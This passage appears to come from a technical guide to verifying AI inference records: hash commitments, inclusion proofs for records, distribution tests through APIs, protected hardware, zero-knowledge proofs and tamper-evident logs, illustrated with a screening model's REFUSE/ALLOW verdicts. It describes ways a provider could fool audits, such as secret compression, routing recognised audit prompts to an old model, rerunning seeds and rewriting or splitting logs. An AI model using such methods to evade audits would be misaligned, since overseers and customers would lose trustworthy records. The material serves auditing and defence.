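2. During every run, the provider saves the scores behind each choice of word piece, and returns a hash of them with the answer. A more compact version saves only which candidates had the highest scores.
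3. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer. Once she has an answer, she identifies herself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider proves that the saved scores lead to the answer, and reports how far they are from the scores that the full-precision model gives at the same points.

The distance in step 4 can be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model refuses with probability 90% and another with 80%, the distance is 0.1. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of word pieces in honest 16-bit runs, at 1.7% in 8-bit runs, and at 11% when a much smaller Llama model replaced it. At these rates, about 17 of the 1,000 sealed verdicts would have distances above 0.1 if the provider had secretly used 8-bit precision, and probably none would if it hadn't. The rates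 come from answers to mathematics and trivia questions, so the rates for the screening model could be quite different.

A single request gives weak evidence about compression. With a strict threshold, Guo and colleagues detected between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers from 8-bit models, depending on the model and the type of question. They suggest auditing 3,000 requests a day and rejecting the provider if four or more look suspicious. Suppose a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and the audit detects 1% of those. On average, three of the 3,000 requests look suspicious. The provider then fails on about 35% of days, and its chance of passing every day for a month is about two in a million.

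The rule also depends on honest requests almost never looking suspicious. Guo and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 100,000 would. They tested only a few thousand requests and none of the honest ones looked suspicious, so they made the estimate by fitting a curve to the honest results. By the rule of three, 3,000 honest requests without a false alarm show only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. If it were that high, an honest provider would average three suspicious requests a day and fail as often as the cheat. An auditor should measure the rate on many more honest requests before accusing anyone.

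Saving and hashing the scores slowed the provider's service by 1% or less. The prototype produced proofs using protected hardware on an ordinary processor, and each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original run. If the screening model takes a tenth of a second per request, proofs for all 1,000 records would take between 11 and 25 hours, which is feasible for an occasional dispute.

Guo and colleagues assume that the provider cheats only to save money and can't tell the auditor from a customer. A provider that wants to change one embarrassing record has a different motive and may be willing to use extra computing time to do it. The method as described also lets the provider draw the random seed for each run. The provider could rerun a request until the model refused, then give a valid proof for that run.

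### Spot checks inside the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks a random path through the network instead of proving the whole computation. The provider commits to the weights in advance. For each run, it also builds a Merkle tree over all the activations and sends the root to the verifier with the answer. The verifier then picks an output neuron at random, and the provider opens that neuron's activation, the activations that feed into it and the connecting weights. The verifier recomputes the neuron's value from these inputs and weights and compares it with the opened activation. It then picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the model's input.

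Checking neurons along a path from output to input tests every layer. Checking neurons at random from anywhere in the network would be simpler, but it works poorly because related models often have similar activations in their early layers and differ mainly in the later ones, so many of the checks would find no difference.

The study compared a Llama model trained for chat with the original model it was trained from, whose weights differ by about 5%. When the verifier used the chat model's weights to check activations from the original, the average error grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A verifier has to allow for rounding, but it recomputes each neuron from the provider's own activations, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. The experimenters also tried to forge activations that fitted the committed weights, by repeatedly adjusting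 them to reduce the error. In about 3.5 million paths, the average error along a path never fell below 0.37.

On one gaming graphics card, committing to a run with this method took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zero-knowledge proof of the same model took 388 seconds. But the method's proof for one path is larger than the zero-knowledge proof, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the model's weights and activations to the verifier.

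A single path can easily miss a small forgery. Suppose the provider sets one neuron in a layer of 4,096 to a false value and computes everything after it correctly. Only the check on that neuron fails, and a random path through the layer has about one chance in 4,096 of including it. The verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the forgery. The study argues that its results for substituted models extend to attackers of any kind when the model has only two possible outputs, because an attacker can then only flip the answer. That claim seems too strong for the screening model, since one extreme value might be enough to turn ALLOW into REFUSE. The study leaves open how to protect against arbitrary forgeries in large language models.

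| Method | What the verifier needs | What the provider has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Weights, seed, matching hardware and software | Use deterministic kernels | Runs took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long in Thinking Machines Lab's test |
| TOPLOC | Weights | Store fingerprints during the run | 258 bytes per 32 word pieces |
| Token-DiFR | Weights and seed | Use the agreed seed | Nothing extra for the provider |
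| IMMACULATE | The hash of the model | Save scores and produce proofs on request | Service up to 1% slower; proofs take 400 to 900 times as long as a run |
| Sampled paths | A commitment to the weights | Commit to the activations and open some of them | 5.8 milliseconds per run and 3.4 megabytes per path |
| Comparing answers | Access to the service | Nothing | Many repeated requests |

### Comparing answers through an API

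Most customers can use a model only through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers. They can't see the weights or scores, and often can't set the seed. They can still send the same prompts on two dates and test whether both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They wanted to know whether a company that offers an open model really serves that model, but a customer can use the same statistics to compare March with October. Karvonen and colleagues describe how it works. The tester chooses a measure of similarity between two answers, such as the number of positions at which they have the same character. For each prompt, the tester then computes

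average similarity within March + average similarity within October − 2 × average similarity between March and October

If nothing has changed, two answers from different dates should be as similar as two from the same date, so the result should be close to zero. Two one-word verdicts have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the model refused a request with probability p in March and q in October, the formula reduces to 2(p − q)², so the test checks whether the refusal rate for each request has changed.

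The tester also needs to know how large a total chance alone could produce. One way to estimate this is to pool the March and October answers to each prompt, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the total. The tester repeats this, say, 10,000 times. If the real total is larger than 99% of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Zhu and colleagues followed in 2025 with a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. For each prompt, the tester generates about 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, the ranks across all the prompts should be evenly spread. The tester needs the model's weights. An auditor who holds the sealed March model could run this test on the October service.

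Guo and colleagues object that tests based only on answers need many requests and that a provider can evade them by switching models at random. If the provider sends a tenth of all requests to a cheaper model, any change in the refusal rate is a tenth as large, and the tester needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it. Karvonen and colleagues add that many different texts fit the same distribution, which gives a dishonest provider more freedom than a fixed seed would. For an open model, they suggest sending requests at a temperature of zero, where no seed is needed, and scoring the answers with a trusted copy. They tried this on several companies that serve a Llama model. The tester needs the model's weights but no help from the provider.

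### Has the screening model changed since March?

Suppose a customer group obtains the 1,000 opened records in October and sends the same requests through the API, where it can't choose the seeds. If the model still has a 90% chance of refusing each request, about 180 of the new verdicts should differ from the old ones. Reporting that the model had reversed 180 of its decisions would be accurate but misleading, because readers would think its behavior had changed.

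The direction of the differences is more useful. If the model has not changed, about 90 refusals should become ALLOW and about 90 ALLOW verdicts should become REFUSE. Suppose instead that 144 refusals become ALLOW and 84 ALLOW verdicts become REFUSE, lowering the number of refusals from 900 to 840. A split at least this uneven happens by chance only about once in 10,000 tests, so something has probably changed.

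Comparing totals can miss changes that cancel out. If an update lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 50% for 50 requests and raised it from 50% to 90% for another 50, the total number of refusals would stay about the same. If the provider had sealed ten verdicts for each request in March, and the group collected ten more in October, it could apply Gao and colleagues' formula to each request and add up the results. The sum would be about 32, while chance would usually move it by only about two in either direction. A provider that expects others to check its service through the API should therefore seal several runs of each request with different seeds.

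Even a clear difference doesn't prove that the provider replaced the weights. The provider may have edited the system prompt, changed the temperature or added a filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model. The software may insert today's date into the prompt. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, or may send requests to a smaller model when the service is busy. Rounding differences from batch size are a less likely cause, because they should change verdicts in both directions.

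Faulty software can have the same effect. Karvonen and colleagues cite an error at Anthropic that prevented its models from choosing the most likely word pieces and went unnoticed for weeks. As a result, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. The tests compared how each company's version called other software with how a reference version did, and some companies scored only 61 to 72% for similarity.

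The group can narrow down the cause by repeating the test. If it sends the requests at several times of day and the refusal rate falls only at busy times, the provider is probably switching models or settings under load. If the group has tested every week since March and the rate changed only once, in a week in July, and was steady before and after, an update that week is the most likely cause. To learn whether the update changed the weights or only the system prompt, the group needs evidence from the provider, such as attestation or a new sealed record that an auditor can check.

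If the group finds no difference, the provider may still have changed the model. It has had the 1,000 requests since March, so it could recognise them and send them to the old model while sending everything else to the new one. *Towards Verifiable AI* mentions a similar trick called fairwashing, in which a provider uses an unbiased model only during an audit. A careless provider might return the stored verdicts instead, but the group would notice because all 1,000 would match when about 180 should differ.

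Prompts the provider doesn't recognise give much better evidence. The auditor from the April test could have sent 1,000 of her unopened requests through ordinary customer accounts that month, mixed in with other traffic, and sealed the verdicts herself. If she sends them again in October from different accounts, the provider can't easily tell which requests belong to the test.

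## When the inputs cannot be shared

All the replays and comparisons described so far require the recorded requests. The 1,000 requests in the seal of 20 March contain customer numbers and often details of an illness, so the provider may be unable to show them to outsiders. An auditor who wants to reuse test questions also has a reason to keep them secret. When inputs are withheld, most verifiers will have only the digests.

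### What a digest shows on its own

In its simplest form, the commitment to a record is c = H(salt, input, output). A verifier can use c only to check whether a salt, input and output she has been given hash to it. Without the input, she can't replay the run or judge whether the request was typical. She also can't tell whether a model produced the output or an employee typed it.

No test of the commitment c can show whether the output came from a model, because c hides its contents. If such a test existed, anyone could use it to distinguish a commitment to a real record from a commitment to an invented one, so c would leak information about the record. Salting prevents such leaks, which protects the customer's privacy but equally protects a provider that invents its records.

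A Merkle tree doesn't prove that a model produced the outputs recorded in it. A short program could write REFUSE 900 times and ALLOW 100 times, pair each with random bytes as its input, and build a tree with a valid path for every leaf. It would finish in under a second without running any model, and a timestamp authority would sign the root like any other.

### Record 417 and three verifiers

Record 417 contains a request for a sick note and the verdict REFUSE. The customer who sent the request already has part of the input. If the provider gives her the salts and the other fields, she can recompute the commitment and follow its path to the root. A match shows that the record contained her exact words by 20 March, and she knows the request is real because she sent it. She needs the full text of any part she checks, so a provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret has to commit to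 the prompt and the request separately.

She still can't confirm the verdict, because the provider made the sealed runs separately from the ones that answered its customers. If the model refuses nine times in ten, an accurate record would differ 18% of the time from the verdict she originally received. A signed receipt from the day of her request would show what she received, but not what happened in the sealed run.

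An auditor who will get the record in October can only store c until then. She should keep her own copy of the root and its timestamp so she doesn't depend on the provider's copy. In October she can check the hashes and replay the run. The delay does her little harm, because the provider had to commit to the record in March, before it knew what she would ask about.

A journalist who will never see the input is in the weakest position. Suppose the provider opens only the output, by giving her the word REFUSE, its salt and the digests of the other parts. She learns that a record with REFUSE in position 417 existed by 20 March. The hidden input could be a request for a sick note or the instruction "Reply with the word REFUSE". If the provider opens all 1,000 outputs, she can count 900 refusals, but she doesn't know how many of the requests should have been refused.

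South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe results on a private test set as "information-free in a vacuum" in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, but they see a use for comparisons. If the provider publishes a digest of the hidden requests and tests two versions of its model on them, 900 refusals from one version and 840 from the other would show that something changed, as long as the journalist has other evidence that both versions ran.

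### Scoring a test against hidden answers

Sometimes checking whether two answers match is enough. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing test questions together with a hash of each correct answer. A developer can then score a model by hashing its answers and comparing the hashes, without seeing the answer key. This could suit questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, where the answers might help an attacker.

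The answers have to match exactly. "Influenza A" and "influenza A virus" have unrelated digests, so the question must specify the exact form of the answer. The method doesn't work for grading essays.

Short answers are also easy to guess. Anyone scoring the test needs the salt, so it has to be public and can't prevent someone from guessing an individual answer. Someone can find a yes-or-no answer by computing two hashes. If the answer is one of 100 million known chemical compounds, the gaming card that computes 27.7 billion hashes a second could try them all in about 0.004 seconds. This format would not hide the auditor's labels in the April test, ALLOW and REFUSE, so she kept their salts secret until the verdicts were in.

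A deliberately slow hash function makes guessing slower. At one second per hash, trying 100 million compounds takes about three years on one computer or just over a day on 1,000, while an honest developer needs only one hash per question. But a capable language model could rank the compounds by plausibility. If the right one is among its first 1,000 guesses, the search takes at most 17 minutes on one computer, and the matching digest confirms the answer that the author wanted to hide.

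### Inspection by a third party

The journalist could rely on an inspector whom the provider allows to see everything. The inspector hashes the 1,000 records with their salts on her own computer and compares the result with the root in the timestamped statement. She can then replay the runs, read the requests to judge whether they are typical, and phone some customers to ask whether they sent them. Her signed report quotes the root, so the provider can't later present it as a report on different records.

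Inspection can cover more than any of the technical methods, because a person may notice problems that nobody thought to test for. It probably takes days or weeks of skilled work, and the provider has to pay for it again with each new seal. Everyone else has to trust that the inspector is competent and honest, even though the provider usually pays her. She is also one more person who sees the customers' requests.

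The provider can limit the exposure by opening a random subset. After the provider seals the records, a public random number determines which 50 of the 1,000 the inspector sees. If all 50 are sound, the inspector can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 6% of the records are bad. If ten of the 1,000 are false, opening 50 gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and the inspector would need to open about 260 for a 95% chance. Record 417 has only a 5% chance of being among the 50, so random opening is much better for checking the whole collection than for settling one customer's dispute.

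If customers have to consent, the sample may no longer be random. People who asked for something embarrassing are more likely to refuse, and a provider that handles the replies can report a refusal whenever a record looks bad. The inspector should contact the customers herself and count each missing record as bad. If five of the 50 customers decline, the upper bound rises from 6% to about 20%.

### Escrow and delayed release

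Some inputs need to stay secret only for a while. The provider can give its records and salts to an escrow agent, such as a notary, who agrees to release them on a fixed date, say 20 March 2029. The agent should hash the files on arrival and compare the result with the sealed root. Otherwise the provider could deposit random bytes, and nobody would find out until the release date. The records need little storage, since 1,000 records of 2,000 bytes take up two megabytes.

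Verifiers have to trust the agent not to lose the files, and the provider has to trust the agent not to release them early. The provider can reduce both risks by encrypting the files and splitting the key among five agents so that any three can rebuild it. The files can then still be released if two agents disappear, and two dishonest agents can't open them. Alternatively, the provider can encrypt the files so that only the value the drand beacon publishes on a chosen future date unlocks them, but then nobody can cancel the release, even for a good reason.

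Until 2029, other verifiers know no more than the journalist. Customers' medical details will probably be just as private in 2029, so escrow is a poor solution for record 417. Escrow is better for test questions, because their author may be happy to retire them after a few years.

A laboratory could also use escrow for the model itself, in three steps:

1. It publishes a digest of each deployed version as part of the model's name, and runs the model deterministically so that others can replay it later.
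2. It runs its pre-release safety tests inside protected hardware, which signs the complete transcripts and digests of the inputs.
3. It deposits a copy of the model with the same digest, for release under conditions that it fixes in advance. One possible condition is that public models have already overtaken this one on every risk the laboratory tracks.

After the release, anyone can hash the model and replay the transcripts. But somebody has to decide whether public models have overtaken it, and the laboratory may have commercial reasons to say they haven't. A fixed date would avoid this dispute, although the model might still be dangerous by then. The deposit should also include the software that runs the model, but the graphics card needed for an exact replay may be hard to find several years later.

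### Attestation by protected hardware

Protected hardware, or a trusted execution environment, encrypts part of a computer's memory and keeps out all other software, including the operating system. The processor hashes the software it loads into this area and signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer. It also signs a nonce from the verifier, so nobody can reply with an old signature.

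Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies this to research funding. The agency wants to hide its model and scoring rules, because applicants would otherwise write for the model. The applicants want evidence that the agency applied its declared rules to their actual proposals. For each proposal, the design works as follows:

1. The agency hashes the original file, removes hidden text and metadata, and hashes the cleaned text. It logs both digests.
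2. The processor hashes the model, scoring rules, prompt and software, and signs the result.
3. The software inside the protected area checks the cleaned text against the log, adds the prompt and rules, and runs the model. It then hashes the full input and the output.
4. The software signs all of these digests together with the output and an RFC 3161 timestamp, and the agency stores the package in an append-only log.

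A verifier with the package makes five checks. She validates the processor's signature, compares the hash of the software and model with a list the agency published beforehand, hashes the output to see that nobody changed it, and confirms that the timestamp predates the dispute. She also checks that the digest of the original file matches the proposal the applicant submitted. Only this last check requires the proposal itself, and the applicant has a copy.

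With a similar package for record 417, the journalist could confirm that an approved model received some hidden input and returned REFUSE. If the hardware is sound, this rules out the possibility that an employee typed the verdict, but she still wouldn't know what the input was. In the grant design, the agency cleans the proposals outside the protected area, so an auditor with the original file has to repeat the cleaning to check that the agency didn't remove a strong paragraph along with the hidden text.

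The package also doesn't include a run number. If the model's output varies, the agency could score a proposal ten times and keep the result it preferred, and the package would still pass all five checks. To prevent this, the protected software would have to count its runs or take its seed from a rule that the agency can't influence. The digests of the inputs also have no salt. This matters little for a forty-page proposal, but if a request submitted through the web form is short, the journalist could guess its text and check the guess against the digest.

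Bicakci warns that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list of approved models, and would prefer that an independent body keep the list. Even an honestly kept list doesn't establish a model's quality, because attestation would confirm a biased model's output as well as a fair one's.

Unlike the grant design, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* comes with measurements, taken on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Hashing the weights took about a minute and was done once, at startup. Signing with the hardware's own key added at most 0.18% to the time of a computation, and less than 0.02% when the hardware certified a temporary key and used that instead. In earlier benchmarks that the paper cites, the protected hardware itself slowed computation by less than 7%. With overheads this small, a provider could probably attest every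 request.

The output can reveal an input that the hardware hides, unless the output is a one-word verdict. A refusal such as "I can't write a note about Chloé's back injury" gives away both the name and the injury. The study tested its three models with prompts that tried to extract private details from a document. Two of them repeated such details word for word every time, and the third did so 57% of the time. The rate fell to about 1% after extra training and with another model checking the answers and rewriting any that leaked. An automatic tool decided which details counted as sensitive, so the true rate may be higher. The check took 8.6 seconds and a rewrite another 29.4, compared with two or three seconds for the original answer.

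The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the hardware's built-in software and the service that checks its signatures. Neither design fully defends against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things such as timing or power use. In the sick-note dispute, the provider under suspicion owns the machine and can experiment on it indefinitely, so a cautious verifier might ask the provider to use a machine in someone else's data centre.

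Protected hardware can also hide the auditor's questions from the provider and the provider's model from the auditor. Bicakci mentions earlier work on "attestable audits", which run safety tests inside such hardware. In the April test, the auditor could have sent the hardware her encrypted requests and labels, and the provider could have sent its weights. The hardware would have released only the error rate, and the auditor could still have used all 50,000 requests in later tests.

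### Zero-knowledge proofs from 2024 to 2026

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. For record 417, the provider would prove that it knows weights, an input and a salt such that the weights have the published digest, the input and salt give the published commitment, and the model returns REFUSE on that input. The journalist would see only the digests, the verdict and the proof.

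South and colleagues built a general system for proofs about models. The software converts a model into a long list of equations and generates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The provider runs the model normally, saves the input and output, and computes the proof later, so customers don't have to wait for it. The provider can publish a separate proof for each output, or prove just the overall accuracy and keep the outputs private. A customer who doubts a later answer can challenge the provider to prove that a model with the same digest produced it.

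This system was practical only for tiny models. Each proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key, although a verifier could check it in 2.7 seconds. At 2,781 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 one-word verdicts would take 32 days, and a useful screening model would probably have thousands of times as many parameters.

Systems designed for language models were much faster, even in 2024. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, credits zkLLM, a 2024 system, with the first proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters. Each proof took less than 15 minutes, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a newer proof system. *Toward Web 4.0* also reports that zkPyTorch took 150 seconds per word piece on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Proving times still depend heavily on the software and hardware. In *Bits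 Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, took 104 seconds on an ordinary processor for a text of only 16 word pieces.

In April 2026, Bicakci considered proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters too computationally demanding to use. By November, two new systems, Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, had changed this. Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 word pieces with the same Llama model that Anthropic used. The FlashProve figures below are mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

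| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, of which each word piece uses about 17 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 word pieces | 16,384 word pieces |
| Speed on one graphics card | About 110 word pieces a second | About 44 a second for a text of 4,096 |
| Proving time compared with an ordinary run | 72 to 94 times as long | 41 to 50 times as long |
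| Size of a proof | 19 megabytes for 1,024 word pieces | 141 megabytes for 4,096 word pieces |
| Time to check a proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers randomly chosen words | No | Yes |

The two overhead figures use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. If the screening model were as large as the one in the FlashProve test and every request used all 1,024 word pieces, proving all 1,000 verdicts would take about two hours and 40 minutes on one card. The verifier would download 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend nearly five hours checking them.

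Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary arithmetic can vary from run to run. Solberg found that Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next word piece at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, he cites disagreement rates of 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text. The provider would therefore have to use the whole-number version from the start. If it ran the ordinary model in March, it couldn't produce a valid proof in October for any record where the two versions disagree.

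Solberg also points out gaps in what FlashProve covers. By default, a proof checks only the next word piece after a given text. An optional setting checks every word piece in a reply, but by a looser standard. Under that setting, a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete. The default setting would work for a one-word verdict if the provider lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, includes test runs of proofs for full replies.

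The main difficulty for the journalist is that FlashProve hides the model but not the question. According to Infobae, a verifier needs the model's published fingerprint, the question and the answer. That is enough for the customer, who has her own question. To convince the journalist, the provider would have to keep the request secret too and prove that it matches the commitment in record 417. Hashing a 2,000-byte request takes very little computation compared with running a large model, so this should add only slightly to the total computation.

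Sable isn't a zero-knowledge system, and each proof reveals some values from the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a secret model, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

A provider can save time by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and includes one run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its main tests do not use a public random number to choose the sample. In practice, a verifier should require one, because otherwise the provider could change one layer and keep making new seals until the sample missed it.

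A valid proof also depends on correct software. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify FlashProve's protocol. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. Infobae reports that the time needed to make a proof might leak information about the weights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy the system.

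Even a perfect proof for record 417 would not show whether the hidden request was typical. South and colleagues suggest publishing a digest of a private test set with separate proofs of facts about its contents. Similarly, the provider could prove that the request used one of the form's standard wordings followed by a nine-digit number, which would rule out "Reply with the word REFUSE". To show that a real customer sent it, the provider would have to prove a further fact, such as that the request carried the customer's valid signature.

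| Remedy | Whom or what outsiders have to trust | Main cost for 1,000 records | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The inspector | Days or weeks of skilled work | Anything the inspector missed |
| Random opening | The inspector and the source of the random number | The privacy of the customers in the sample | Whether any particular unopened record is true |
| Escrow | The agents | A wait of months or years | Everything inside the records until the release |
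| Attestation | The manufacturer, the hardware and whoever approves the models | A minute to hash the weights and a small slowdown | What the hidden input was, and whether the provider made other runs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Hours of computing for a large model | Any fact about the input or other runs that the proof doesn't cover |

### Digests and data-protection law

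The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. An unsalted digest of record 417 is almost certainly personal data, because a gaming graphics card could link it to a customer number in about two seconds.

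A salted digest is personal data, at least for the provider, which can link it to the customer as long as it has the record and the salt. Under the GDPR, such data is pseudonymised, which means nobody can connect it to a person without additional information that the organisation stores separately.

The journalist doesn't have that information, so the answer may be different for her. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that a banking authority had sent to a consultancy with codes in place of the writers' names. The court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for every recipient, because it depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify the people concerned. By that reasoning, the published root of the tree is probably not personal data for most readers.

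If the customer asks the provider to erase her data, the provider can delete record 417 and its salt, but it can't recall every copy of the digest. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the EU's advisory group of data-protection authorities compared deleting the key of a keyed hash to replacing a value with a random number and destroying the table that links the two. It accepted that an attacker would find the hash very hard to reverse, but still classed the method as pseudonymisation. France's data-protection authority took a similar position on blockchains in 2018. It recommended commitments and said that deleting the secret information comes close to erasure but is not erasure in the strict sense.

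A good mathematical argument supports the view that deleting the record and salt should count as erasure. A 32-byte salt already makes the guessing attack infeasible, and a 64-byte salt gives stronger protection. There are 2^512 possible 64-byte salts but only 2^256 digests, so if SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 2^256 salts connect any given record to the published digest. Even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell from the digest whether the record was a request for a sick note or for a vaccination certificate.

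But deleting a salt is hard to do and harder to check. The provider has to remove it from its backups and from any files it gave to an inspector or an escrow agent, and the customer can't see whether it has done so. If the provider derived all 1,000 salts from one secret key, it can recreate salt 417 for as long as it has the key. If it destroys the key, it can't open any commitment whose salt it hadn't stored separately. If the provider sealed the customer's record individually, someone who knows when she used the form might also recognise the record from its timestamp.

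If every copy of the record and salt is gone, the argument that the data has been erased seems stronger, because nobody can learn anything about the customer from the remaining digest. A regulator could still disagree, since *EDPS v SRB* didn't concern deleted salts. A provider that expects erasure requests should use an independent 64-byte salt for every record and leave out customer numbers that no verifier will need.

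Erasing salt 417 also destroys evidence, because without it neither the provider nor the customer can use the seal to prove whether the model refused. A provider might welcome an excuse to delete an embarrassing record. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data it needs to establish or defend a legal claim, so the provider can generally keep record 417 until the dispute is over. After it deletes the record, the other 999 remain verifiable, because their paths need only the digest of record 417.

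## Keeping a sealed log of a deployed system

The March seal and the April test each covered a visible total of 1,000 runs, so a missing run would have left a gap in the numbering. Suppose the provider now wants to log every request the screening model handles, about 10,000 a day. Nobody knows in advance how many requests there will be, so the provider can leave out an entry it wants to hide. The verifier still has to check the entries for alterations, but detecting missing ones is much harder.

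### A chain of four entries

The provider can log its requests in a hash chain, built like the one for linked timestamps:

L(n) = H("link", L(n−1), commitment n)

Real links have 256 bits, but you can work out a toy version by hand. In this version, REFUSE counts as 1, ALLOW counts as 2, and the starting link is 10. Each new link is the previous one multiplied by 7, plus the value of the new entry, keeping only the last two digits.

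| Entry | Original verdict | Original link | Verdict after tampering | Rebuilt link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | REFUSE | 71 | REFUSE | 71 |
| 2 | ALLOW | 99 | REFUSE | 98 |
| 3 | REFUSE | 94 | REFUSE | 87 |
| 4 | REFUSE | 59 | REFUSE | 10 |

In entry 2, the model allowed a forged sick note, and the provider wants to change the logged verdict to REFUSE. If the provider changes only the verdict, a verifier who recalculates the link for entry 2 gets 98, but the log has 99. If the provider also changes that link to 98, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the link should now be 87 but the log has 94.

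Removing entries from the end is easier. If the provider deletes entry 4, the links 71, 99 and 94 still form a valid chain of three entries, and nothing in the file shows that a fourth existed.

The provider can also change entry 2 and recalculate every link after it. The new links are consistent with one another, so the chain still passes every check. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small logging library that recorded 100,000 entries at about 39 microseconds each. At that rate, the provider could rebuild a year's log of 3.65 million entries in less than three minutes. Nakrani concedes that anyone who controls the storage can rewrite the log undetected unless an outsider holds the latest link.

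Published tests of hash chains can look better than this. Nakrani's library detected all 500 random deletions in its author's tests. Deleting the last entry of a bare chain leaves no trace in the chain, so either the tests never removed that entry or the checking program knew how many entries to expect. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, including the last. The chain caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the last entry both times.

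*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says that auditors can replay a hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it. To detect truncation, the auditor also needs a later link or the number of entries, obtained from an independent source. The provider can supply both by having an outside service timestamp the latest link and the count every hour. The provider can then rewrite undetected only the entries it has added since the last timestamp.

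### Merkle logs and consistency proofs

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses a growing Merkle tree instead of a chain. The operator adds entries as new leaves and regularly signs the root together with the number of entries. If the provider's log used this design, it would hold 3.65 million entries after a year, and an inclusion path would be only 704 bytes.

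Each signed root describes the log at one moment, so an auditor who saved Monday's root needs evidence that Tuesday's log still contains the same entries. She can get it from a consistency proof, which shows that Tuesday's log begins with all of Monday's entries in the same order.

Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday, and write N(1–4) for the digest that covers entries 1 to 4:

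- Monday's root = H("node", N(1–4), N(5–6))
- Tuesday's root = H("node", N(1–4), N(5–8))
- N(5–8) = H("node", N(5–6), N(7–8))

The provider sends N(1–4), N(5–6) and N(7–8). The auditor hashes N(1–4) and N(5–6) together and compares the result with Monday's root. She then computes a root from all three digests and compares it with Tuesday's. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs. If the provider had changed entry 2 overnight, the two roots would depend on different values of N(1–4), and no single proof could match both roots unless the provider had found a hash collision.

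These proofs stay short as the log grows. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only three kilobytes of proof.

### Different logs for different people

A consistency proof connects the auditor's new root only with her own old one, so the provider could keep two logs and extend both every day. Entry 2 could record ALLOW in the auditor's log and REFUSE in the journalist's, and both people would receive valid proofs. They would discover the fraud only by comparing roots for the same number of entries. The provider's signatures on two different roots would then be clear evidence against it.

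Few people will compare roots every day, so independent witnesses can do it for them. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log. When the provider sends a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. The witness never needs to see the entries. Verifiers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are five witnesses and three must sign each root, two conflicting roots need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. One dishonest witness may therefore be enough for the provider to deceive people. If four must sign, at least three witnesses must have signed both roots, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

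Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain for the same purpose. The provider's software groups entries into batches and sends each batch's root to a small program on the blockchain, which stores it under the provider's account. If two roots claim the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. In ten tests with a second, conflicting log, comparing that log with the blockchain revealed the problem every time, while checking the log by itself never did. The provider has to announce its account in advance, because otherwise it could record the second log under another account.

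### Events that never reach the log

These methods protect only the entries that the provider makes. If the provider's software skips the log whenever the model allows a suspicious request, the chain still has no breaks, everyone sees the same root, and the witnesses sign it.

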